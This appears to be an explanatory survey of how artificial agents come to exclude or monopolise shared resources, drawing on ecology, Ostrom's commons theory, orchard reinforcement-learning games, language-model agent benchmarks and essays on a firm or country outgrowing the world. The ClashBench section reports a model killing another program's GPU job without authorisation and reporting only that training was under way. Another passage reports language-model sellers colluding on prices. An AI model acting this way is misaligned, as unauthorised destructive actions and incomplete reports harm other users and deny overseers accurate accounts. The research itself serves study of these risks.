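# Competitive Exclusion and Monopoly over Shared Resources among Artificial Agents

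## Shared resources, exclusion and how control is measured

Artificial agents are programs that repeatedly observe their surroundings and choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Several agents often depend on one resource that cannot serve them all, such as processor time, disk space, bandwidth or, in many simulations, fish or apples. Competition can leave a single agent or a small coalition in control of the resource and the rest without enough to do their work. Ecologists call a related outcome competitive exclusion. When two species live on the same limited resource, the one with even a slight advantage comes to dominate, and the other dies out or finds another way to live. Economists study the same problem in terms of ownership and waste. Interest in artificial agents is newer and partly practical. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report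 for Australia's industry department, lists agent populations that "capture shared infrastructure" among the failures of whole systems of agents.

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) sets up a small instance of the problem with five coding agents, each a large language model that acts through software tools. The agents work in parallel on separate tasks, each rebuilding a program from only its compiled executable and documentation. In the basic set-up, each has 25 minutes and 1,000 credits. An agent can find out what its executable does only by running it, and all five share one machine that serves one agent at a time. They bargain for access by stating how long a slot they want, which place in the queue and what they will pay. They can also message each other privately before all of them vote on the order. Waiting in the queue counts against an agent's 25 minutes, though bargaining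 does not, so a long slot for one agent leaves less time for everyone behind it. Kumar and colleagues capped the slot length, partly to stop an agent from monopolising the run with one long slot. Without the cap, a single successful request could have used up the other four agents' time without any agent attacking another.

### Commons, stock and flow

The shared machine resembles what the political scientist Elinor Ostrom called a common-pool resource, or commons. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, Ostrom (1990) defined it as a natural or man-made resource system large enough to make it costly, though not impossible, to keep people from benefiting. What one user takes from a commons, such as a fish, is no longer available to others, whereas many people can use the same public good, such as a weather forecast. Her examples include fishing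 grounds, irrigation canals, bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, where users take processing time.

The word "commons" describes a resource without specifying who may use it. *Private and Common Property Rights* (Ostrom, 2000) criticizes scholars for confusing the resource with the rules for using it. Under open access, nobody has the right to exclude others, and no rule limits how much anyone takes. Under common property, a defined group uses the resource and may exclude outsiders. Governments, firms and individuals can also own a commons. A computing cluster with accounts, quotas and a scheduler is a common-pool resource, but hardly an open-access one. Its operator can easily exclude outsiders by refusing them accounts. Restraining admitted users is harder, and most conflicts between artificial agents arise among those users.

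Every commons has a stock, which is the amount of the resource present, such as the fish in a lake, and a flow, which is the amount the resource yields in each period. Users can take from a renewable resource indefinitely as long as their average withdrawal does not exceed its average replenishment. But each harvester keeps its whole catch and bears only part of the damage to the stock. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) explain in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that standard economic theory therefore predicts each harvester will keep taking while its gain from one more unit exceeds its share of the cost. Restraint by one harvester does not help, because that harvester gives up its catch and still suffers from everyone else's.

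Processor time only partly fits this picture. It does not regrow, heavy use today does not reduce tomorrow's supply, and unused hours cannot be saved for later. Too many users cause queues and slow service, like too many cars on a bridge. Ostrom points out that even a bridge can fail under loads its engineers did not allow for, so the contrast with resources that regrow is not absolute. Results from an experiment in which greedy agents strip an orchard bare therefore need care when applied to a computing cluster.

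### What artificial agents share

Contention between working agents is easiest to observe in computing. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) logged activity between July 7 and August 1, 2026 on Harvard's research cluster, which has more than 122,000 processor cores and 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Users who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of the users observed but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs submitted, 29.1% of the processor core-hours and 42.7% of the GPU-hours. Agents also queried the scheduler, itself a shared resource, 3.18 times per submitted job, compared with 1.87 times for humans. These figures show heavy use, but they do not show that agents controlled the cluster or that other users went short. Zheng and colleagues also caution that people who run agents may differ from those who do not. Researchers with large workloads may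 have been the first to adopt the tools.

Agents on one machine can collide over much humbler things. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClashBench*, assembled 268 test cases over 55 types of resource, among them file locks, network ports, memory, disk space, database connections, licence seats and GPU memory, along with meeting rooms and travel reservations. In each case a task A is already running when an agent receives a request to carry out task B. For a resource with a measurable capacity C, the two tasks conflict when

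C(A) + C(B) > C,

that is, when what A occupies and what B requires exceed the total, or when running both would push B below the performance it needs. A lock or a port has no meaningful quantity, and there the conflict consists in two claims that cannot both stand. Xie and colleagues kept a case only if B succeeded with the resource free, met the obstacle while A held it, and succeeded again once A let go. That procedure rules out tasks that were broken to begin with.

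Research on learning agents more often uses an invented resource. Perolat and colleagues simulated an orchard in which apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and agents can remove one another from play for 25 time steps. Unlike a rented GPU, the orchard has a stock that agents can destroy, and the experimenter can count every apple.

### Depletion, displacement and barring

An agent can end up with nothing in three different ways, which are easy to confuse. Suppose four agents pick apples in one orchard.

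In depletion, all four agents pick so fast that the trees stop bearing fruit. They all lose, including the fastest picker, and none of them controls a resource that is still worth having.

In displacement, one agent picks an orchard's fruit more efficiently than its rivals and leaves them too little, without acting against them directly. The rivals dwindle, though the orchard may go on bearing fruit. This is the mechanism behind classical competitive exclusion.

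Barring requires an act against a rival, such as driving it off, blocking the only entrance or taking control of the queue. The rival would then go without even if the resource were plentiful. ClashBench gives examples from software. In one run, GPT-5.5 was asked to start a training job and found the GPU in use by a live program. It terminated that program, began training and reported only that training was under way. In 44.5% of all runs under default instructions, the requested task succeeded and the task already running failed. The agents had the technical privileges to do this but not the authorisation. The victim was usually a program or a booking rather than a second agent able to respond, so the figure measures readiness to displace an occupant more than success in a contest.

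Depletion, displacement and barring can overlap. Depletion can make barring worthwhile, because apples are more worth fighting over when few are left. A task that slows its neighbours by using a processor heavily displaces them, and if it does so to make them fail, it comes close to barring them. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A limit on total harvest addresses depletion but does little for an agent that has been barred from the resource.

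### Control of a commons and monopoly in a market

"Monopoly" usually means a sole seller who can raise the price, so that buyers pay too much. The sole controller of a commons decides how much anyone takes from the resource, and the harm falls on rival users who get too little. Ostrom's 1990 chapter is explicitly limited to harvesters who have no power over the market in which they sell.

Artificial agents can produce the market problem without any commons. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three language-model agents sell identical goods with a production cost of 10 over ten rounds. The sellers were not competing for any scarce input, and none of them could stop another from selling. A run counted as collusive if prices drifted upward or the sale price stayed at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with a bare description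 of the market, none of five when the prompt recommended long-term returns, and three of five when the prompt added a patient, reward-seeking persona. Five runs per condition are too few to rank the prompts.

Courts have not always distinguished control over a shared resource from control over its price. In the 1950s, fishing unions on the coasts of the United States tried to limit entry to their waters and cap the catch. Ostrom recounts that the Department of Justice successfully prosecuted the unions under the Sherman Antitrust Act, although they could not have moved prices much because there was an active international market in fish.

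Control is also distinct from ownership. Perolat and colleagues, following economic usage, call an agent with exclusive access to a resource its owner. For Ostrom, a property right is an enforceable authority that others have a duty to respect, and the right to exclude is only one of several, along with the rights to enter, harvest, manage and sell. An agent that keeps others away by knocking them out has the power to exclude them but may not have the right to do so.

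### Measuring control

The simplest measure is an agent's share of the total return. In a group of N agents, let Rᵢ be the return of agent i, the sum of its rewards over an episode of T time steps. Its share is Rᵢ / ΣⱼRⱼ. This measures how much one agent took, but not how the remainder was spread or whether the resource survived. Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures for the group as a whole, each averaged over episodes.

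**Efficiency** is the reward of the whole group per time step:

U = (Σᵢ Rᵢ) / T

The text describes this as an average over players, but the formula divides by T, so U grows with group size if each agent's return stays the same.

**Equality** comes from the Gini coefficient, the standard statistic of income inequality. It adds up the differences between all pairs of returns, scales the sum by the total, and subtracts the result from 1:

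E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

If four agents have returns of 97, 1, 1 and 1, the leader differs by 96 from each of the other three. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 6 × 96 = 576. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, so E = 1 − 576/800 = 0.28. Equal returns give E = 1. If one agent takes everything, E falls to its minimum of 1/N, which is 0.25 here. A score of 0.25 therefore means total capture among four agents but not among twelve, where the minimum is about 0.08. More generally, if k agents split everything evenly and the rest get nothing, E = k/N.

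**Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ is the mean time step at which agent i receives a reward

S is about 50 if four agents strip an orchard at a steady rate in the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode, and about 500 if they harvest evenly to the end. The measure is awkward for studying exclusion because an agent shut out from the first step collects nothing, so its tᵢ is undefined.

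**Peace** counts the agent-steps that were not spent shut out of the game:

P = (NT − total steps that agents spend in time-out) / T

Dividing by T gives P a maximum of N, not 1. With four agents, P is 4 if none is ever knocked out, 3.75 if one spends 250 of 1,000 steps in time-out, and 1 if one agent keeps the other three out for the whole episode.

None of these numbers is enough on its own to identify a sole controller. Four agents that collect five apples each before ruining an orchard have perfect equality. Low equality with P at its maximum suggests displacement, but P depends only on time-outs, so it is also unaffected when an agent blocks a doorway with its body. An agent may also take most of the apples while the others still have plenty.

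### A formal definition of monopolisation

That last possibility is the one that Huang and colleagues exclude by bringing in need. Let Kₜ be the capacity of a scarce resource in period t, and xᵢₜ the amount that goes to agent i. Each agent has a task that requires some minimum total, Cᵢ. Over a horizon of T periods, a coalition M, which may have a single member, monopolises the resource if two conditions hold:

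Σₜ Σᵢ xᵢₜ ≥ (1 − ε) Σₜ Kₜ, where i runs over the members of M

Σₜ xⱼₜ < Cⱼ for at least one agent j outside M

A coalition monopolises a resource when it takes at least a share 1 − ε of the total capacity, for some small ε, and at least one outsider gets less than its task needs. The returns of 97, 1, 1 and 1 show what the second condition adds. Suppose these are units of a total capacity of 100. If every task needs one unit, no agent falls short and there is no monopolisation. If every task needs ten, the agent with 97 units has monopolised the resource, with ε = 0.03. Equality is 0.28 in both cases.

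The definition concerns outcomes, so an observer can apply it without guessing at an agent's motives. But it also covers cases in which nobody did anything objectionable. In the GPU queue that Huang and colleagues used for their own experiment, three agents need 30 cheap hours between them and only 20 exist. A rule that served complete jobs in order of arrival would give ten hours to each of two agents and none to the last, which would satisfy both conditions without any manipulation. The definition also excludes an agent that uses 60 units and guards the remaining 40 so that they lie idle, because its share of capacity is too small.

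A finding of monopolisation therefore leaves most of the important questions open. It does not show whether the agent or coalition gained the resource by outgrowing its rivals, keeping them out, or exploiting the queue's rules. Nor does it show how much of the resource, and of the effort that could have gone into using it, the contest consumed, or whether the losing agents' principals (the people or organisations they act for) have reason to accept the result.

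## Displacing rivals by outgrowing them

In the early 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* together, with a constant daily supply of food and fresh water. *P. caudatum* dominated at first, but *P. aurelia* recovered and eventually became the only species left. It won by eating food that *P. caudatum* needed, without attacking it. Gause could keep *P. caudatum* alive by changing the food and water, so the outcome depended on the conditions he set.

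Gause's name became attached to the competitive exclusion principle, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin summarized in 1960 as "complete competitors cannot coexist." Two species that depend on the same limited resource, and live in the same way, cannot both persist at constant numbers. Stated this way, the principle risks being true by definition, because whenever two species do coexist, an ecologist can reply that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. A testable version has to predict which species will win, and the ecologist David Tilman supplied one around 1980.

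### The R* rule

Let R be the amount of the resource and Nᵢ the number of agents of type i. Each agent gains at a rate aᵢR, since a plentiful resource is easier to gather, and pays a running cost mᵢ. Growth per agent is then

(1/Nᵢ) dNᵢ/dt = aᵢR − mᵢ

The type holds steady when gains equal costs, which happens at

R*ᵢ = mᵢ / aᵢ

When the resource level R is above a type's R*, the type multiplies and draws the resource down; when R is below R*, the type shrinks and the resource recovers. A type alone therefore brings the resource to its R*. If several types share the resource, the one with the lowest R* keeps growing until R is too low for the others, and they die out.

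For example, if type A has a = 0.02 and m = 0.4, its R* is 20. If type B has a = 0.01 and m = 0.1, its R* is 10. With the resource at 100, A grows at a rate of 1.6 per period and B at 0.9. The two rates are equal at R = 30, and B's is higher below that. When R is between 10 and 20, B still grows while A shrinks.

Now let the resource regrow at 0.5R(1 − R/100) per period, so that regrowth is slow when the stock is near zero or near its ceiling of 100. With only A present, the stock settles at 20 and yields a flow of 8, which supports 20 agents at 0.4 each. Suppose a few B agents then arrive. At a stock of 20, each B agent gains 0.2 and needs only 0.1, so B expands while A's numbers hold steady. B's expansion pulls the stock below 20, and A starts to lose members. The stock eventually settles at 10, with a flow of 4.5 that supports 45 B agents and no A agents. If a few A agents were introduced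 then, they would shrink at a rate of 0.2 per period, so the outcome doesn't depend on which type was there first.

The largest flow this resource can sustain is 12.5, at a stock of 50. A was already well below that maximum sustainable yield, and B's victory then cut the flow by almost half. B won because it can survive on a smaller stock, which doesn't make it better at looking after the resource. If a more careful type C had a population that settled with the stock at 50, A and B could both invade, growing at rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and either would drive C out. B would also lose its advantage over A if its agents gathered only half of what they could, because their a would fall to 0.005 and their R* would rise to 20. A sole controller could choose to hold the stock at 50, but no one in this model chooses the stock level.

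The flow falls here because both R* values are below 50. If they were 80 and 60 instead, the frugal type's victory would raise the flow from 8 to 12. The process favours a low R* in either case, and whether the resource then yields more or less depends on the R* values.

Experiments with plankton have mostly supported the R* rule. There are fewer tests on larger organisms, partly because it is hard to make only one resource scarce. In a rival theory of plant communities, growth rate and size determine which species wins, and some experiments have supported this theory over Tilman's. The disagreement stems from the R* rule's assumption that a plant twice as big takes up twice as much of a resource. A tall plant that shades its neighbours takes more than its proportionate share of the light, which makes size itself an advantage.

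### The feedback that artificial agents need

Organisms need food to survive and reproduce, but software agents die or reproduce only if someone designs the system that way. In the simulated orchard of Perolat and colleagues, the number of agents is fixed, and an agent that gathers almost nothing stays in the simulation with a low return. Competition there therefore cannot eliminate a kind of agent.

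The R* rule applies only if gains add capacity and losses remove it. Suppose a firm hires out several kinds of agents, spends the proceeds on running more copies of whichever kind covers its costs, and switches off copies that don't. R is then the amount of work available, a is how readily an agent turns that work into income, and m is what the agent costs to run. The kind that can break even on the least available work takes over. The rule also applies if gains add budget or computing power instead of copies, with N counting units of capacity instead of agents. But a principal who keeps paying for a loss-making agent can delay exclusion until the money runs out.

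Training can also create feedback. Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) used it in *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)*, inside a single learning agent with nine alternative strategies. Only the strategy that had acted learned from the reward. The other eight trained on the same experience with the reward set to zero, so they learned to assign no value to whatever that strategy already exploited. In a test with simulated molecules, joining two red ones earned a reward of 0.15 and joining two green ones earned 0.25, but red was easier to discover. Under ordinary training, all nine strategies settled on red. Under the new method, two found green early and eventually all nine did. Exclusion helped the strategies leave a poor niche but did not keep them in separate niches.

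### When rivals can coexist

Two types can coexist if different things limit their growth. Two species of plankton may live together when one runs short of nitrogen first and the other of phosphorus, provided each has the lower R* for one of the two. An agent short of graphics memory and one short of bandwidth are in a similar position, because each competes mostly with its own kind. Coexistence generally requires each type to limit its own growth more than its rival's, so that a type that becomes rare recovers. Ecologists test this by introducing a few members of each species into an established population of the other. Both introduced groups must increase. In the worked example, only B increases when rare.

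Making the types more equal slows exclusion but does not prevent it. If an operator kept shutting down B agents at a rate that raised B's effective running cost from 0.1 to 0.19, B's R* would be 19 and A would still lose, though much more slowly.

Type A also survives on any machine that B cannot reach. Even where both can reach every machine, the weaker competitor may persist by arriving first. In the forests around Yellowstone, for example, red-backed voles keep deer mice from the food in old growth, but deer mice are quicker to colonise ground that a wildfire has cleared.

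In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked how so many species of plankton could live on so few resources, and suggested that the seasons change before competition can eliminate the weaker species. In the model here, however, swings in the resource can't save type A, even though it grows rapidly in good times. If B persists over a long stretch without growing forever, its average growth rate must be zero, so R must average 10. A's average growth rate is then 0.02 × 10 − 0.4 = −0.2, however wide the swings. Fluctuation can save A only if growth is not a straight-line function of the resource, for example because A can store food in good times for use in bad ones.

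### Foragers in summer and winter

Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulated agents with that ability. They forage on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each cell holds up to 4 units of food and regrows 1 unit per generation. An agent uses 3 units per generation, keeps any surplus, and dies only when it cannot meet its needs. The two competing species differ only in how readily they breed. Once the other requirements for reproduction are met, a fast breeder has a 1 in 10 chance of reproducing (1 in 15 in some runs), and a slow breeder has a 1 in 80 chance.

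In a permanent summer, ten fast breeders entered a population of 100 slow ones. The slow breeders died out in all ten runs, after 654 generations on average. They lasted 1,223 generations against the one-in-15 breeders.

This result is consistent with the worked example, even though the faster grower lost there. That grower, A, consumed a lot just to keep running, whereas Stevenson's fast breeders consume no more than the slow ones. Stevenson does not calculate an R* for either species, but the food stores are consistent with the rule. Fast breeders filled the grid until each had very little in reserve, while slow breeders on their own built up large stores.

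That thinness became a liability in winter. In one version, cells then held at most 2 units, less than an agent burns, so an agent's survival depended on what it had saved. On their own, the slow breeders lasted more than a million generations. The one-in-10 breeders, which reliably won in summer, died out on their own in all 110 runs, after 35,000 generations on average. When they started with 100 agents instead of ten, they did not survive the first winter.

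Stevenson found narrow zones between these extremes in which both species persisted. With seasons of 41 generations, and invaders that bred at one in 10 or one in 12, it took 310,000 generations on average for one species to disappear, and one of the ten runs still had both after a million. The fast breeders did better there than alone, because slow breeders took up space that fast breeders would have filled with offspring, and so kept them from overbreeding. Neither species survived the first winter if fertility was slightly higher, and the invader drove out the resident if it was somewhat lower. Even inside the zones, runs that differed only in their random numbers ended in quick extinction, slow extinction or lasting coexistence. In a second version, where food regrew more slowly in winter, the slow breeders repeatedly fell to a single agent from about generation 50,000 but survived until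 generation 150,000, so a snapshot of near-total control would have been a poor guide to when exclusion would follow.

### Language models that pay for their own words

In Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, the agents are language models and the running cost is their own output. Five models start with a stock of energy and pay for every token, or fragment of text, that they generate. They earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and models that solve the same question split the reward. A model at zero shuts down, and only a donation from another can restart it. The cost of a call is

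C = 0.015 × T × S^0.5

where T is the number of tokens and S the model's size in billions of parameters. A model of size 9 thus pays 1.5 times as much per token as one of size 4. The table gives averages over five runs of 30 rounds in which each model's goal was to maximise its own energy. The last column comes from a separate experiment without the size factor.

| Model | Size | Rounds active | Energy spent per round | Energy gained per unit spent | Same, without size factor |
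|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30.0 | 126.9 | 1.39 | 2.67 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 104.1 | 1.13 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 140.2 | 1.42 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 | 329.9 | 0.55 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 | 451.1 | 0.38 | 1.51 |

The small models stayed active throughout, while the large ones' energy ran down. The largest model used more than three times as much energy as any small one, partly because its charge per token was higher and partly because it wrote more. When the charge did not depend on size, all five models stayed active for all 30 rounds and gained more energy than they used. These figures contradict Hansen and colleagues' own abstract, which says that larger models use more energy than they gain even under that condition. Removing the size factor equalized the charge per token, but it also lowered the charge for every model, to half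 for the small ones and a third for the largest.

This fits the R* rule only in part. The large models do resemble type A. Multiplying the average efficiencies without the size factor by average spending gives a rough income of 230 units per round for the largest model and 117 for Nemotron, which spent the least. The largest model gathered more but also cost more, and its cost decided the outcome once tokens were expensive. However, no model could turn a surplus into copies or extra capacity, and none could draw down a stock, because fresh questions appeared every round. Hansen and colleagues also did not run the large models without the small ones. The large models may well have gone broke with no rivals at all, which would make this more a test of whether models could cover their own costs than of displacement.

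The scarcity experiment strengthens that suspicion. With 6 questions per round instead of 12, the small models still lasted all 30 rounds. The 8-billion model's active time fell from 14.0 rounds to 9.2, but the 9-billion model's rose from 5.2 to 7.2. If the large models had failed for lack of work, halving the work should have reduced active time for both. With only five runs per condition and wide variation between runs, neither shift is strong evidence.

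The result also depended on the goal the models were given. When the goal was to maximize the group's total energy, small models gave energy away to restart large ones. The two large models then lasted 19.2 and 10.4 rounds, but Gemma shut down at least once in two of the five runs, and no model gained as much energy as it used. The donations, like support from a generous principal, kept high-consumption agents running to the detriment of low-consumption ones. Competitive models hardly ever attacked. They could spoil a question for everyone using little energy, but did so only four times across all the runs.

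### When size breeds growth

In the R* model, twice as many agents gather twice as much and cost twice as much, so a large population has no edge over a small one. A different kind of displacement becomes possible when size itself speeds up growth. Let an agent's capacity x grow according to

dx/dt = g xᵖ

With p below 1, returns diminish and a smaller agent catches up in relative terms. With p equal to 1, both grow by the same percentage. With p above 1, returns increase, and the larger agent grows by a higher percentage than the smaller. For any p other than 1 the solution is

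x(t)¹⁻ᵖ = x(0)¹⁻ᵖ + (1 − p)gt

Two agents that start at 10 and 5, with g = 0.1, stand as follows after five periods:

| p | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.6 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 16.5 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 228 | 25.7 | 8.9 |

The last row assumes that agents reinvest their gains continuously. If they reinvest only once per period, the ratio is 3.6, so the result depends heavily on the speed of reinvestment. The formula also makes the leader's capacity infinite after about 6.3 periods, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth before some other limit takes hold.

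Here the agent that starts ahead wins, and frugality does not matter. The follower has lost nothing yet, since it grew fivefold. The leader displaces it only if both need something whose supply does not keep pace with their growth. If they divide a fixed amount of computing time in proportion to their capacity, the follower's share falls from a third to a tenth, which may be too little to run its tasks.

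### Could one country outgrow the rest?

There is some historical reason to take p above 1 seriously. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in world output sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, although income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he argues that if machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. He models this with Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), which is the equation above with p = 2. The country with the largest economy then grows fastest and ends up with nearly all of world output, without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AI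 to accelerate growth much.

Trade makes it harder for a country to outgrow its rivals. Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so a country with 25% of world output would lose to a bloc of all the others. To win, a country needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through a lead in AI, and that the United States and its allies together already have it. No country is self-sufficient, especially in computer chips, but he thinks a country with more than half of world output could cut its trade ties, accept a temporary fall in production and still come out ahead.

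He finds copying the hardest objection to answer. The leader has to invent new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart and imitate it. To stop them, a government would have to prevent its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. The historical evidence is mixed. Japan and South Korea have nearly caught up with American income per head. Yet according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Britain's income per head rose from about 5 times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times today. Forethought's essay concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading.

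A winning bloc might also split. Of 100 equal parties, 51 could combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson answers that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away, and that a shared ideology may hold a bloc together. A coalition of artificial agents with neither a government nor a shared ideology would be more vulnerable to splitting in this way.

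Davidson gives a single company much worse odds of outgrowing the rest of the world. Suppose it held a monopoly on frontier AI for long enough to acquire $1 trillion of physical capital, and then had nine months before its rivals caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in time, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings make $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time nearer a year. He later judged the scenario more plausible, because the company might by then have far better AI than his first estimate assumed.

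In comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader thought copying would be far too slow to matter. If the leader advanced at 100 times the normal pace while human engineers abroad still needed months to take a product apart, whatever they learned would be obsolete before they could use it. Davidson replied that the followers would have capable AI too, and that this would speed up copying as much as invention. He conceded that a six-month lead during very rapid AI progress might leave followers too far behind to copy in time. But he expected their AI to catch up once that burst ended, with years of industrial growth perhaps still to come. He also doubted that the leader could simply bypass firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, which could hold out for a large share of the gains.

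In the same discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace questioned whether outgrowing its rivals would let a country control them. He observed that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that the essay had overlooked this. He replied, more speculatively, that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which at some point would probably let the country disarm a nuclear rival. That may be so, but the country would then be getting its way by force, whereas the original argument was that growth alone would be enough.

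## Learning to keep others out by force or occupation

An agent does not need to outgrow its rivals if it can keep them away from the resource, and it can learn to do so without being programmed to. Perolat and colleagues trained agents in a simulated orchard, which they called the commons game, where the only reward was for collecting apples. The agents learned to drive one another off. Many later experiments use some version of this game.

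### The commons game

The orchard is a grid on which twelve agents move and collect apples. Each agent can see only 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, after which the orchard returns to its starting state. An eaten apple can grow back in the same place, with a probability that depends on how many apples are left within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
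|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The waits apply when the number of neighbouring apples stays the same. A thinned-out patch recovers slowly, and a patch that loses its last apple stays bare until the episode ends.

Each agent can also fire a beam, five squares wide, that removes anyone it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the target loses time it could have spent picking, and the agent that fired loses a smaller amount of time aiming. An agent would have to hit a rival 40 times to keep it out for a whole episode. In earlier orchard experiments with human participants, players could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues preferred removal because it changes what happens in the orchard as well as the scores.

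The agents learn by reinforcement learning: they try actions and come to repeat those that earned reward. Each agent learns separately, from what it sees and the apples it collects. They cannot talk, make agreements or see one another's scores.

As a baseline, Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map, where an agent moving at random would sometimes eat every apple. The trained agent came close to the best possible harvesting route and kept the orchard productive. A lone agent has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, because no other agent can take it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents that includes the orchard, points out that with other agents present, an agent that leaves the last apple risks losing it, so it does better to eat it.

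### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Twelve agents on a large open map went through three phases of training. At first they wandered at random and ate whatever they came across. Even so, the group's total harvest was already close to the highest it would ever reach. Over the next several hundred episodes, the agents learned to head for the densest patches and not to fire the beam, because firing it brought no noticeable benefit.

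From about episode 900 the agents picked apples so efficiently that they stripped the orchard roughly halfway through each episode, and nothing could grow back. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random. Anyone watching a single agent would have seen it harvest more skilfully but collect fewer apples, so Perolat and colleagues needed measures for the group as a whole.

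The recovery began with fighting, around episode 1,500. When hardly any apples are left, an agent benefits from removing a rival with its beam, because it then gets the next apple. The agents learned this under extreme scarcity, then used the beam when apples were increasingly plentiful. Peace, which measures time not spent shut out of the game, declined steadily. Efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, and the apples now lasted through the whole episode.

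This happens because an agent in time-out isn't picking. If the beam hit each of the twelve agents 20 times per episode, each would miss half the episode and on average only six would be harvesting. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended, and their final sustainability was considerably lower.

Later summaries can make this sound gentler than it was. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) says that agents adopt more sustainable harvesting strategies in the last phase. In the original account, the pressure on the orchard fell because agents kept forcing one another out. The recovery did not require a single agent to control the orchard, and every agent could both fire and be hit.

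### One armed agent among twelve

Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn to hold territory by giving the beam to only one of the twelve. The armed agent learned to control a small area and drive the others out of it. It moved over less of the map than they did and collected more apples. The other eleven had most of the orchard to themselves and generally stripped it, while the armed agent generally kept its own patch well stocked.

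The armed agent was in nearly the same position as the agent trained alone. An apple it left on the tree would probably still be there later, along with any new ones that had grown around it, so it benefited from waiting. The eleven other agents could not count on this. The result is evidence of how exclusive control affects the agent that has it, and the experimenters had chosen that agent in advance by arming it. The experiment does not show that guarding one corner made the orchard as a whole better off.

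### Rooms with doors

The next experiment removed the built-in advantage by letting all twelve agents fire. Perolat and colleagues used four maps to vary how easy it was to defend an area. In the first, walls divided the orchard into regions with a single entrance each. The second had the same apple layout but two more entrances per region, and the third had no interior walls. The fourth had single entrances again, but the apples in one corner grew closer together and therefore regrew faster.

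Inequality was greater where agents could shut one another out more easily. Three of the maps had identical apples, so the difference in inequality among them must come from the walls. To see whether the same agent kept winning, Perolat and colleagues took the agent that had earned most in the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. On the map with extra entrances and the one without walls, its early success brought no lasting advantage. On the map with single entrances and equally rich regions, the first agent to learn how to guard a region took most of the reward for a long time, but its lead eventually faded. On the map with one richer region, the others never caught up.

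The difference may have arisen because a late learner on the even map could find another region just as good, whereas the uneven map had only one best region, which was already occupied.

Harvests can remain unequal within each episode even when one agent's lead fades across episodes. Suppose four of the twelve agents each held one region and split the harvest equally, while the other eight got nothing. Equality would be 4/12, or 0.33, in every episode, even if different agents held the regions each time. Only the uneven map produced both low equality within episodes and a permanent winner across them.

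Defensible rooms have since become a standard test. In the first edition of the Melting Pot games, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), the intended solution for a closed map is for as many agents as possible to capture a room each by zapping anyone who comes through the corridor. An agent that controls the entrance then has a reason not to overharvest, and can hold its territory indefinitely. *Melting Pot 2.0* also describes a map where two agents start inside an area with two entrances and have to defend it together. Anyone the beam removes reappears outside and has to get back in past a guard. The two insiders form a small coalition against everyone else, and each has to rely on the other to guard its entrance and leave enough apples on the trees.

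Apples regrow more slowly in the second edition than in Perolat and colleagues' original environment, so overharvesting is harder to undo. At each step, a spot with three or more apples nearby has a 0.025 chance of regrowing an apple. A spot with only one nearby has a 0.001 chance, an average wait of 1,000 steps.

*Melting Pot 2.0* treats exclusion as the best known solution to these maps. It says that agents could in principle harvest just as much, with less inequality, by taking turns, but that its developers have never seen agents learn this spontaneously. It also says that its score would not reward turn-taking, because the score is the average return per agent and ignores how the apples are distributed. Good performance on these maps may therefore mean that an agent has become good at locking others out. *SocialJax* (2025), a later set of games, includes both the one-guard and the two-guard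 maps.

### Why everyone ends up tagging

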